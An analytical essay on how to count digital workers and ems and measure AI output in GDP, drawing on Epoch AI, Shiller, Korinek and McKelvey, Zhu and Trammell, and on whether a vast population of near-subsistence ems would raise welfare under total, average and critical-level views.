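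Hornbeck and Logan note that for ordinary capital, the only costs that generally need to be considered are those its owner bears, such as depreciation. The same is true of a digital worker without interests. But suppose each digital worker in the invented example has interests, costs $1,350 a year to run, and would need $1,500 a year to be willing to do its work. The difference of $150 per worker is a cost that none of the totals in the table of output would show. For all ten trillion workers, it comes to $1,500 trillion a year, which is as much as all human income.

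### Fast minds, short-lived copies and shared models

Anyone who decides that digital workers are persons still has to decide what counts as one person. Humans are easy to count because each has one body, lives for years and thinks at about the same speed as everyone else, but none of this has to be true of software.

Suppose a computer can run either one em at 1,000 times human speed or a thousand ems at human speed. If running costs are proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes, the two options cost the same and might do the same amount of work. If they do, income per head is a thousand times higher in the first case. A company could therefore raise measured income per head among its ems by running fewer of them faster.

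Copies that last only an hour create the opposite problem. If one follows another all year, there are 8,760 copies in total but only one at any moment. If they earn $2,000 between them that year, dividing by all the copies gives 23 cents each, which looks like extreme poverty even though each copy earned it in an hour. Demographers avoid this problem by dividing a country's yearly income by its average population, not by everyone who was alive at some point in the year. By that method, the copies' income is $2,000 per head.

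AI models that serve many users are harder to count because one set of software and hardware can play many roles. Shiller gives the example of one model, running on one cluster of chips, that plays a hundred virtual friends. He would count a hundred individuals, because he counts the relationships that users see, not the machines behind them. He estimates that a virtual friend would be active for about six hours a week. A model that played a million of them would hold an average of about 36,000 conversations at once, and its weekly hours would equal those of 150,000 full-time employees. The head count could be one, 36,000 or a million, depending on whether it covers models, active conversations or lasting relationships.

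In other cases, many copies might act as one. For example, a thousand copies of the same em might pool their earnings, pursue the same goals and not mind which of them continues. Dividing this group's income by a thousand might be as misleading as dividing a person's income by the number of cells in their body. Economists already treat some groups of humans as units. Lindert and Williamson measure inequality between households instead of between earners, partly because everyone in a household uses its property. But they still count the members separately when they calculate income per head.

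The most relevant test for a group of copies is whether their interests can conflict. If one copy can be worse off while the others gain, the group's average hides that copy's loss, just as a family's average would hide one child going hungry. If their interests can't conflict, how the group's income is divided makes little difference to its welfare. An employer would still need to know that a thousand workers were available.

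Measuring by running time avoids many of these difficulties. The last column of the table below gives the years of human-speed thought that each case produces in one calendar year.

| Case | Possible head counts | Years of running time per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| One mind at 1,000 times human speed | 1 | 1,000 |
| Copies that last an hour, one after another | 1 or 8,760 | 1 |
| One model with a million virtual friends | 1, about 36,000 or 1 million | about 36,000 |
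| A thousand copies that act as one | 1 or 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each case has a single running time, even if people disagree about how many individuals it involves. Income per year of running time also shows whether digital workers earn enough to keep running, regardless of how fast they think.

Running time can't replace a head count for every purpose. If retired ems run at a thousandth of human speed, a billion of them would count as only a million. That is reasonable for measuring the amount of experience, but not for deciding how many beings can own property or have a right not to be deleted. Running time also doesn't establish whether a system has any experience at all, since a chatbot and an em could run for the same number of hours.

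### Counts of digital workers and digital minds

Chopra (2025), in *The Invisible Economy*, points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment but has no framework for measuring what AI agents can do or how they affect the economy. He proposes a census that would identify agents and list their capabilities. He writes that the ordinary census works because people have addresses, and that agents would need something similar. The census would also need an agreed unit, because counting models, chips or conversations would give different totals.

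Epoch AI estimated, using data from around September 2025, that OpenAI had the hardware to run 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate compares the number of tokens models process with the amount of thinking people do in a working day.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models produced per day, using two methods. Dividing the computing power OpenAI had for running models by the computation needed for each token gave 10 to 100 trillion. Multiplying about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each, then adding a quarter for other uses, gave about 20 trillion. The combined estimate was 19 trillion.

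One way to convert tokens into workers is to compare them with human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens a day would equal about 80 million workers. But a model's token might be worth less than a token of human thought. On a set of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work requires 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million digital workers. The estimate of 7 million combines the two approaches.

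Converting tokens into workers by completed work and by thought can give increasingly different counts as models improve. If a new model needs half as many tokens for each task and OpenAI still produces 19 trillion tokens a day, the number of workers doubles when the unit is an hour's worth of completed work, but stays the same when it is an hour's worth of thought.

A third conversion, used in some earlier estimates, divides computing power by that of a human brain and gives a much lower number. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the same hardware could run about 116,000 brains around the clock, a sixtieth of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI says its estimate is about 500 times larger, which doesn't match its own numbers. If each brain worked only eight hours a day, the hardware could supply about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of Epoch AI's figure.

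All these numbers measure capacity for tasks that AI can already do. They don't mean that OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs, because most jobs also include tasks that the models could not do. The world workforce was about a hundred times larger than 7 million or more, and Epoch AI concluded that 7 million digital workers would not have been enough for explosive growth even if they could fully replace people. But 7 million was far more than the roughly 10,000 people who worked at the leading AI companies, so the effect on AI research could have been much greater. The figure covers only OpenAI, and the hardware has grown since then. Li and Bye's projection for the whole industry is 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

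Shiller counts digital minds, which he defines by how a system appears and behaves. A system qualifies if it has several of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and develop, and general intelligence. He leaves open whether any such system is conscious, because it is easier to tell which systems look like candidates for moral concern than which deserve it.

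He estimated the number from both demand and supply. For demand, he considered possible uses, such as virtual friends, therapists, robot pets and replacements for office workers, and estimated how many customers would adopt each. For supply, he projected the growth of computing power and assumed that 0.01 percent of it would run digital minds in a moderate scenario and 0.1 percent in an optimistic one.

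Together, the demand and supply estimates suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but the uncertainty is very large. The upper end of Shiller's 95 percent range for demand rises from 2.3 billion in 2030 to 91 billion in 2050. In the optimistic supply scenario, computing power could support about 500 million in 2030 and 284 billion in 2050. Shiller expects demand to be the tighter limit in most cases, because people will run out of uses for digital minds before they run out of chips.

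He also tried weighting the numbers, since some digital minds would be active only briefly and would barely qualify as minds. Each of the five traits gets a score from 1 to 3, and if n is the sum of the scores,

degree of mindedness = n² / 225.

The maximum score of 15 gives 100 percent. A virtual friend scores 14, or 87 percent. He multiplies the percentage by the number of systems and the hours they run. A million virtual friends, active for six hours a week, would then count as much as about 31,000 systems that had the maximum score and ran continuously. In his median projection, virtual friends and robot pets dominate the weighted total. In the average across all his projections, digital employees and researchers dominate, because their numbers are enormous in a few scenarios.

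Squaring the score is a judgment call, which Shiller defends by arguing that the traits reinforce each other. Because the lowest score for each trait is 1, a system with only a trace of each of the five traits still scores 5 and counts as 11 percent of a full mind, so nine such systems equal one full mind. Enough simple programs could therefore make up most of the weighted total, even if none of them seemed much like a person.

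Epoch AI's and Shiller's estimates may overlap very little. A coding agent that starts fresh on each task does plenty of work but might hardly count as a digital mind. A character in a computer game could count as one without doing anything an employer would pay for. Epoch AI's method is therefore better suited to estimating output per worker, and Shiller's to estimating income per being with interests. Adding the two estimates would count some systems twice and would not produce a meaningful population.

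Hanson's forecast depends on copying that continues as long as it is profitable, which neither estimate includes. Epoch AI estimates what existing hardware could do, and Shiller assumes companies will build digital minds to meet human needs, which limits their number. The upper end of Shiller's range for 2050, 91 billion digital minds, is less than 1% of the ten trillion digital workers in the invented example.

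## How output is measured when the workers are computers

Income per head depends on total output as well as on who counts as population. To compare output between two years, statisticians start with spending in dollars and divide it by a price index, an average of many price changes:

real output = spending / price index.

The correction for price changes is usually small. If spending rises 5 percent and prices rise 2 percent, real output rises about 3 percent, and any sensible price index gives nearly the same answer. But if the price of one important good halves every month, measured growth in real output depends almost entirely on the choice of index.

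### Computing and food

A hypothetical economy produces only food and computing. At first it makes 100 units of each, and every unit costs $1. Over the next twelve months, the quantity and price of food stay the same, while each month the quantity of computing doubles and its price halves. At the end of the year, people buy 100 units of food for $100 and 409,600 units of computing, also for $100.

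| Method | Output after a year, as a multiple of the start | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent, with no correction | 1 | never doubles |
| Prices at the end of the year | 2.0 | 12 months |
| Prices updated every month | 64 | 2 months |
| Prices at the start of the year | 2,049 | 1.1 months |

At the starting prices, a unit of computing counts as much as a unit of food, so computing dominates the total. At the final prices, the 100 units of computing from the start of the year are worth 2 cents, and output rises only from about $100 to $200.

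The United States had this problem in the 1990s, when computer prices were falling quickly. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) reports that US economic growth in 1998 was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. Whelan saw no reason to treat any one year's prices as special. People also would never have bought so many computers at the old prices.

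Since 1996, the US Department of Commerce has used a chained index. It calculates growth between neighboring periods and multiplies the results:

growth factor = √(growth factor at old prices × growth factor at new prices).

In each month of the example, output grows by 50 percent at that month's old prices and by 33 percent at its new ones. The formula gives 41 percent, and twelve such months multiply output by 64. Under chaining, however, the parts no longer add up to the total. Whelan warns that subtracting real computer output from real GDP makes the rest of the economy seem to grow more slowly than it did.

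### What doubles when the economy doubles every month

Over short periods, the growth rate of a chained index is the average of the goods' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. Computing accounts for half of spending in the example, so output doubles every two months although computing doubles every month. Output would double about every 32 days if computing's share were 95 percent, and every 20 months if it were 5 percent.

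The meaning of "the economy doubles every month" depends on what buyers spend their money on. Ems would spend most of their income on hardware, power and cooling, so an index weighted by their purchases would closely follow the quantity of computing. An index weighted by the purchases of humans, who need food and housing, might barely rise. Ordinary GDP weights all final purchases by dollar value, and it includes the ems' purchases only if their upkeep counts as consumption.

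Spending can also shift away from the goods that grow fastest. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives an example with two goods. At first people make only one good, and GDP grows 2 percent a year. Then full automation arrives and also makes a second good possible. Productivity grows 30 percent a year for both goods until people spend only one dollar in 67 on the first. From then on, output of the first good doubles every year and output of the second stays constant. People's tastes keep the first good's share at 1/67, so

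GDP growth = 100 percent / 67 = 1.5 percent a year.

GDP now grows more slowly than it did before automation. If nobody had invented the second good, GDP would be doubling every year, but people would be worse off.

*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, an essay by John Wentworth, argues that real GDP mostly tracks goods that technology has not revolutionized, and so could look smooth even if AI suddenly became far more capable. One reader replied that this is how the measure should work, because the billionth transistor is put to less important use than the first. The reply is convincing if the aim is to measure what buyers gain from a little more of each good. But a country with 4,096 times as much computing could have much greater military or scientific power, even if its consumers no longer cared about faster phones.

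Going back to old prices would not solve this. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines that someone turns the oceans into orange juice. Output measured at the old price of juice would rise enormously, although the economy would hardly have changed in any way that matters. He also shows that chained output can depend on the order of events. For example, an economy that invents string quartets and later gives them up can end with lower real GDP than one that never had them, even though both produce the same amount of food. In general, a chained index avoids this only if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending between goods in the same way at every income.

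For these reasons, Trammell thinks fully automated production could make real GDP grow millions of times faster than it does now, or more slowly. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate.

### From electricity to AI output

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate how much AI the United States produces and how fast that amount is growing. They start with projections of the electricity AI data centers use. They then calculate how many hours the chips run, based on the power each type of chip draws and the mix of chips in use. Finally, they use the chips' speed to convert those hours into a total amount of computing, which rose from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025.

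They calculate spending by multiplying the running hours of each type of chip by its hourly rental price, which gives $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They use the lowest contract price they could find for each chip and assume it stayed constant. As a check, they also estimated worldwide spending from chip sales, which grew by 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025 on this measure. They consider the two estimates consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage.

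Companies use some of this computing to run finished models for users (inference) and some to develop new models. There is very little data on the split, so Korinek and McKelvey assume it is half and half.

For inference, they measure price changes on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They record the lowest price per million tokens among the models at each level of performance. This price falls by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens. But models also write longer answers, using about 2.2 times as many tokens each year. A dollar therefore buys

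35 / 2.2 = 16 times as much AI output,

which means that the price falls by 94 percent a year. With 2.4 times the spending, inference output grows about 39-fold each year.

For model development, Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by about two thirds a year. Each unit of computing therefore achieves almost three times as much, and the amount of computing roughly triples, so this part of AI output grows about ninefold.

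They average the two parts' growth rates, weighting each by its share of spending, and total AI output grows by about 2,300 percent a year. This kind of average favors the faster-growing part. Applying the Commerce Department's formula once to each year's figures would give about 1,750 percent.

### AI as an island

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP". To explain it, they imagine that all data centers and AI laboratories are on a separate island. The island sells AI services to the human economy, imports electricity and human labor, and invests in new models. Its GDP is what it produces for final use or export, minus its imports. Chip imports cancel out because the chips count as investment when the island installs them.

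| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model development | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services sold | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Minus human labor | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |
| Growth in dollars | | 145% | 145% |
| Growth after correcting for prices | | 2,600% | 2,658% |

The $250 billion for 2025 is similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Korinek and McKelvey roughly guess that companies sell AI services for 1.5 times what the computing costs, and that the engineers who run those services cost a tenth as much as the computing. They admit that they know little about AI companies' profit margins. AI GDP is also a gross figure, and a net one would be much lower, because the price of renting a chip includes the cost of the chip itself.

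Adjusted for price changes, AI GDP grows even faster than AI output because the island's imports grow more slowly than its output. In 2023 dollars, AI GDP reaches $31 trillion in 2025, more than the entire US economy produced in 2023. Buyers spent about $164 billion on AI services in 2025, and they would have bought far less at 2023 prices, so the $31 trillion figure does not mean that AI made up most of the economy.

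The island's exports grow 39-fold each year, but its income from them grows only 2.4-fold. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to immiserizing growth, in which a country exports so much more that the price of its exports collapses and it gains little or nothing. The benefit goes to the buyers. The performance of computer chips has likewise soared for decades while their share of GDP has stayed modest.

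### Why little of this appears in ordinary GDP

Most buyers of AI services are businesses that use them to make something else. Like a baker's flour, these services are intermediate inputs, so GDP includes them only as part of the final product. Suppose a law firm spends $100 on AI services and sells contracts to families for $1,000. This adds $1,000 to GDP, $100 from the AI company and $900 from the law firm. If the same $100 buys 16 times as much AI output the next year, but the firm sells the same contracts at the same price, GDP does not change.

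AI counts directly in GDP when it goes to a final use, such as a family paying for a chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) distinguishes this from AI's indirect contribution, when other producers use it as an input. National accounts also count research and development as investment, so some spending on new models enters GDP directly.

Even AI's direct contribution to GDP is hard to find in official statistics. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) help produce the detailed tables behind US GDP at the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Their paper, *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, reports that these tables separately list three types of circular saw blade for woodworking but have no category for AI alone. The bureau could publish a satellite account for AI, a supplementary table that collects one activity from many industries, as it has for the digital economy.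 This account would have to rely partly on private data, because no government agency collects prices specifically for AI products.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvements in AI had passed directly into final products. They call this an upper bound, since nobody knows how much those improvements raise the quality of the products that businesses make with AI. They do not claim that the official figures are far wrong today.

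This bound also depends on which year's prices are used. In 2024, AI GDP was about a third of a percent of US GDP, which was roughly $30 trillion. Growth of 2,658 percent in AI GDP would add about 9 percentage points to US growth at 2024 prices, but less than 1 point at 2025 prices.

### How much cheaper AI has become

The 94 percent fall in price depends on the assumption that models with the same benchmark scores are worth the same to a buyer. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that models with high scores might not have much economic value. People also use powerful models for tasks that a weaker one could do. But their method includes free chatbots, which statistics based on revenue miss.

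Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) objects that quality adjustments describe what companies supply and don't directly measure what buyers value. Extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to a point and little beyond it, so AI output could rise by 2,000 percent without its value rising as much.

Other ways of measuring AI prices give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared two standard methods, using prices from January 2025 to July 2026. A matched-model index follows the price of each model for as long as it is on sale. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how the price of a given level of quality changes:

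log price = constant + β × capability + effect of the month.

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The matched-model index fell by 7 percent a year and the hedonic index by about 40 percent. The matched-model index misses most of the decline because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead launch a better one at a similar price. Half of the hedonic index's fall came in two months, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The hedonic index did not fall from January to July 2026.

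If prices fell by Zhu's 40 percent a year instead of 94 percent, inference output would grow about fourfold a year instead of 39-fold. The two studies cover different periods, and Korinek and McKelvey follow only the cheapest model at each level. But in Zhu's data, even the lowest price among models of at least middling capability fell by only 37 percent a year. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman, much closer to Korinek and McKelvey's, that the cost of completing a task with AI has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price per task, but had too little data on tasks to test the 13-fold figure.

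Benchmarks can also mislead if models have seen the questions during training. Zhu measured capability with a scale anchored to ten benchmarks. Of the nine that could be tested, six showed signs consistent with this problem. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it made the estimated fall in prices smaller. The estimate was 40 to 59 percent a year with the six included, depending on how Zhu treated measurement error, and 29 to 32 percent without them. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which is harder to measure than their ranking.

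Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI output would still be growing extraordinarily fast even if they had somewhat overstated the quality gains. This is true, since it would be growing fast even with Zhu's figures. But a fourfold increase would lead to a very different forecast from a 39-fold one, and it isn't yet clear from the evidence which is more accurate.

### Digital labor as a separate factor of production

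Another proposal is to count AI separately among the inputs to production. Economists usually explain growth by the growth of capital and labor, and attribute whatever is left over to total factor productivity. Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, argue that much of AI's contribution now disappears into this remainder. They propose a third input, digital labor, which would give

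output growth = remainder + s₁ × capital growth + s₂ × human labor growth + s₃ × digital labor growth,

where each s is that input's share of income.

They argue that neither existing category fits. Companies create digital labor by investing, as with capital, but it does the work of employees and receives no wage. It can improve with use, and a new algorithm can make it obsolete almost immediately. They compare the proposal to treating education as human capital, which economists resisted at first and later accepted. They also mention the obvious objection that AI is one more technology and belongs with capital or in the remainder.

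The proposal would make AI's role easier to see, but it would not change total output. It also requires a price index for digital labor, so the dispute about quality still applies. Suppose digital labor receives half a percent of all income. If its measured quantity grows 39-fold in a year, it accounts for about 1.8 percentage points of output growth. If its measured quantity grows fourfold, it accounts for 0.7 points, and the growth attributed to everything else is 1.1 points larger.

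Farach and colleagues also write that a company can use the same AI model for one customer or a million at almost no extra cost. This is true of the software, but each additional answer uses chip time. An account of digital labor would therefore need to separate the model from the hardware, as Korinek and McKelvey do when they treat models as an investment and computing as something the island produces.

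### If AI replaces labor

So far, AI has mostly helped people do their jobs, but it might come to do the work itself. Korinek and McKelvey think GDP might therefore miss more of AI's growth than it missed of earlier improvements in chips and the internet, which could raise output only as far as people made use of them.

In the law firm, AI services now make up a tenth of a contract's value. If AI did nearly all the lawyers' work, that share might rise to nine tenths. A 16-fold increase in AI output could then produce many more contracts, because hardly any human work would be left to limit the number. The same change across the economy would raise AI's share of spending, and so increase the effect of AI's growth on GDP.

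Korinek and McKelvey also expect the price of AI services to fall more slowly, or even rise. Today, a model competes mainly with slightly older models. Once a model can replace an employee, its price competes with a wage. Their index would then grow more slowly while GDP grew faster, and the two could converge.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the two measures might continue to differ widely. In Hanson's growth model, machines can do every job, but the number of machine workers still always grows faster than output because computers keep getting cheaper.

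### The measure the growth-mode forecast needs

AI GDP cannot show whether a new growth mode has begun. It is already growing by 2,658 percent a year, doubling about every two and a half months, while world output grew by only 3.5 percent in 2025. Hanson derived his forecast from data on total world product, so it should be compared with the world's chained real output, counting only final goods.

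The choice of prices matters much more for the next growth mode than for early ones. Trammell points out that people in Malthusian economies produced, in effect, one good, the bundle of food and clothing that keeps a person alive. Hanson's unit for output, the number of people an economy could support, fits such economies well. The equivalent for an em economy would be the number of ems it could run. Chained output would grow at about the same rate as this number if nearly all spending went to running ems, but more slowly if humans owned much of the economy and wanted land, houses and string quartets.

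Hanson's growth model shows how large the difference could be. Its 45 percent a year is measured in ordinary goods, with computers valued at their falling price. A statistician with a chained index would give separate weight to the number of computers, which grows 80 percent a year. At an interest rate of 50 percent, new computers take about a quarter of spending, and growth would be

0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 45 = about 54 percent a year.

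Output would double every 15 months instead of every 18, which is still far from doubling every month.

Official statistics might not show such growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that statistical agencies are often slow to include new products and that GDP omits much of the value of free products. The economy could therefore change rapidly while measured growth stayed below 30 percent a year. The paper responds by widening the range of expected growth rates.

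Physical quantities can help where prices are unreliable. Trammell suggests energy use as a measure of how quickly an economy is using up the resources available to it. This measure requires no price index, but it doesn't capture improvements in efficiency. If chained output grew 4,096-fold in a year while energy use only doubled, most of the growth would have come from higher output per unit of energy.

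## Whether a larger and poorer population counts as a gain

Measures of output don't show whether growth makes the world better. In the invented example, humans become ten times richer and ten trillion digital workers appear, each receiving $1,350 a year. People can reasonably call this a great gain, a disaster or neither, depending on how they value additional lives and whether they think digital workers have lives. Suppose for now that the digital workers are ems and that an em's experiences matter as much as a human's.

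### Total, average and critical-level views

The total view adds up everyone's welfare, so an additional person makes the world better if that person's life is worth living. The average view divides the sum by the number of people. On the critical-level view, an additional life is a gain only if its welfare is above some fixed positive level k. If N people each have welfare u, and zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, then

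total view: N × u

average view: u

critical-level view: N × (u − k).

Suppose that ten billion humans have a welfare of 100 each. An em economy raises their welfare to 110 each and adds ten trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each.

| View | Humans alone | Humans and ems |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion | 11.1 trillion |
| Average | 100 | 1.1 |
| Critical level of 2 | 0.98 trillion | −8.9 trillion |

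No human is worse off in the second world and every em has a life worth living, but it ranks higher only on the total view.

Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) point out in *Population and Welfare*, a study of economic growth, that the average view favors removing people whose lives are good but below average. It can also rank adding miserable lives above adding good ones, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the sadistic conclusion. Adding a million people at −100 to the ten billion humans at 100 lowers the average by only 0.02, while adding ten billion people at 90 lowers it by 5. The critical-level view has the same problem. With a critical level of 2, adding the ten trillion ems lowers total value by 10 trillion units, while adding ten billion people at −100 lowers it by only about 1 trillion.

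### Parfit's repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view comes from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). However good the lives of ten billion people are, the total view ranks some much larger population above them, even if its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

This conclusion is difficult to avoid because a series of apparently harmless steps leads to it. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 100, and ten billion more are added at 50. This hurts nobody, and the newcomers have good lives. Bringing everyone to 80 then removes the inequality and raises total welfare. After 20 such rounds, each of which doubles the population and leaves everyone at 80% of the previous welfare level, about ten quadrillion people have a welfare of about 1.

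Adhami and colleagues list three principles that, with some technical conditions, imply the total view. The first is that making some people better off and nobody worse off is an improvement if the population is fixed. The second is that inequality is not good in itself. The third is that adding a person who values living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse. Anyone who rejects the total view has to reject one of these principles or dispute the technical conditions. In 2021, a group of 29 philosophers and economists argued that the repugnant conclusion is no reason to reject the total view.

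Hanson's forecast resembles Parfit's larger population because copying continues until each em earns little more than it costs to run. But in Parfit's comparison the large population replaces the happy one, whereas ems would join the existing humans. Humans with property could keep excellent lives, but those with only their wages might not.

Parfit's people also differ from ems in having low welfare by definition. Ems have low incomes, but an em that can barely pay for its hardware might still enjoy its life, since beautiful virtual surroundings would cost it very little. One of Caplan's readers at Econlib imagined ems that work half the day and spend the other half as Emperor of the Galaxy. Competition would probably shorten their leisure but have less effect on how pleasant the remaining hours were.

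McCluskey, in his *Book review*, thought most ems in Hanson's scenario would be too comfortable to need charity. He saw a better argument for donations that could increase the number of happy ems, which a utilitarian might prefer to helping today's poor. That argument relies on the total view.

Evidence from humans suggests that poverty removes much of the value of life, but perhaps not all of it. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) asked 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries whether they would take a life-extending drug if paying for it made their households permanently poor. The benchmark estimate is that poverty removes three quarters of the value of a year of life, with a plausible range from half to nearly all. However, the method assumes that a year in poverty is never worse than being dead, so the survey can't establish that every poor life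 is worth living.

Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) cites other surveys as evidence against the romantic idea that people with very little enjoy life as much as richer people do. Human poverty often brings hunger and untreated illness, which Hanson expects ems to escape, so none of these surveys gives a figure for an em's welfare.

### Adding population to growth

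Economists usually report growth per head, which gives no credit for additional people. Adhami and colleagues worked out what growth looks like on the total view. If each of N people consumes c and gets welfare u(c) from it, total welfare is N × u(c), and

welfare growth = v × population growth + growth in consumption per head,

where

v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The weight v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The term u′(c) is the welfare a person gets from one more dollar, so dividing by it converts welfare into money. The result is how fast consumption per head would have to grow, if the population stayed constant, to raise total welfare by the same amount.

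To estimate v, Adhami and colleagues started with the US Environmental Protection Agency's value for preventing one death, $7.4 million. A middle-aged American in 2006 could expect to live about 40 more years, which makes each year worth $185,000. Consumption per head was $38,000, so v was 185,000 / 38,000 = 4.87. One percent more people therefore counted as much as 4.87 percent more consumption for everyone.

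For other times and places, they assumed logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Then

v = 4.87 + log(c / $38,000),

with the natural logarithm, so the weight is lower where people are poorer.

In 101 countries between 1960 and 2019, consumption per head grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year and welfare by 6.2 percent. Population growth accounted for two thirds of the welfare growth. Some countries rank differently by welfare growth than by growth in consumption per head. Consumption per head rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by 30 percent. On this measure, welfare grew by 8.6 percent a year in Mexico and 4.9 percent in Japan. World consumption per head has risen 20-fold since 1500, and welfare 3,700-fold.

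The size of the effect depends on the assumed value of life. Average welfare growth, weighted by countries' populations, is 5.9 percent a year in the main estimate, 4.4 percent if an American life is worth half as much, and 10.6 percent if v is 4.87 everywhere. Adhami and colleagues also assume that people value a year of life gained by being born as much as a year gained by living longer. They claim only that choosing the total view makes a large difference, not that the view is correct.

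The difference is even larger for Malthusian economies. De Long estimates that the typical person lived on about $2.50 a day in both 3000 BC and 1500, while world population rose 32-fold. Ignoring differences between price years, the formula gives v of roughly 1 at that income. Total welfare therefore rose about 32-fold during the farming era, while average welfare did not rise.

In the invented example, v is about 3.9 for a human with $15,000 and 1.5 for a digital worker with $1,350. If a digital worker gets as much from a dollar as a human does, total welfare rises about 390-fold and average welfare falls by three fifths. If the critical level is above 1.5 on this scale, each additional digital worker would be a loss.

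### Welfare at the growth rates in Hanson's model

In Hanson's growth model, the machine workforce grows by 80 percent a year while consumption per machine worker falls by 35 percent, both at continuous rates. Putting these rates into the formula gives

welfare growth = v × 80 − 35 percent a year.

Welfare rises only while v is above 35/80, or about 0.44. With logarithmic utility, v falls by 0.35 a year as the workers get poorer. If it starts at 5, close to the American value, it drops below 0.44 after about 13 years.

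| Year | Workers, as a multiple of the start | Consumption per worker | v | Welfare growth, percent a year | Total welfare, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 5.00 | +365 | 1 |
| 5 | 55 | 17% | 3.25 | +225 | 35 |
| 10 | 2,980 | 3.0% | 1.50 | +85 | 890 |
| 13 | 32,900 | 1.1% | 0.45 | +1 | 2,960 |
| 14 | 73,100 | 0.7% | 0.10 | −27 | 1,460 |
| 15 | 162,800 | 0.5% | −0.25 | −55 | −8,140 |

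Total welfare rises almost 3,000-fold, then falls to zero in about 15 months. After that, each additional worker lowers the total further. With a critical level of 2 on the same scale, the decline begins after about seven years, and on the average view it begins immediately.

These figures are an illustration, not a prediction. They assume that every machine worker has interests and counts as one person, and that all workers consume the same amount, starting at an American's level, and benefit from it as much as an American would. They also leave out humans and hold Hanson's growth rates constant for 15 years. Adhami and colleagues applied their measure to real populations, not to arbitrary increases. A 160,000-fold increase in the workforce is well outside the range for which they defend it.

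The collapse also depends on logarithmic utility, under which life stops being worth living once consumption is low enough. In the main calibration, that threshold is about $290 a year in 2006 prices. Adhami and colleagues also tried keeping v constant, which some evidence on the value of life supports. With v fixed at 5, welfare in Hanson's economy would grow by 365 percent a year for as long as his rates continued, however poor the workers became.

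How consumption is measured may matter even more. Consumption per worker falls by 35 percent a year when measured in ordinary goods such as food, but not when measured in running time, which is most of what an em buys. If running time is nearly all an em needs, its standard of living and v stay the same, and total welfare grows as fast as the workforce, provided that the ems' lives are worth living.

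### Hanson's argument from a sushi chef

In *Jiro Lives Worth Living*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that such lives can be worth living. He starts with a documentary about Jiro Ono, an 85-year-old sushi chef who prefers to work all day, every day of the year. He had seen nobody call Jiro's life a waste, and many people consider it exemplary.

Hanson then changes the story a little at a time. If Jiro gave his sushi away and had enough to eat but few luxuries, his days would be much the same, since he spends most of them at work. If he made plywood with the same skill and fascination, he would have lower status but could be just as absorbed. If other plywood makers were as good as him, he couldn't feel superior to them, but the work would feel similar. Finally, Hanson imagines trillions of ems copied from a few hundred of the most dedicated workers, earning near-subsistence wages but with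 enough food, warmth and health. He asks whether their lives would be worth living too.

This is a good argument against the idea that low pay or low status makes a life worthless. We can learn little from it about freedom, because Jiro chose his work and can stop. His dedication also doesn't show that he is happy. Even the film critic Roger Ebert, whose admiring review Hanson quotes, wondered whether Jiro had regrets.

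In *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that almost all animals, and almost all humans before the last few centuries, lived near subsistence, as a billion people still do. Caplan replied at Econlib that no middle-class parent would feel better if told this about their own child's future. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that he had called the fact worth remembering, not reassuring. The fact supports his view of em lives only if most of those earlier lives were worth living.

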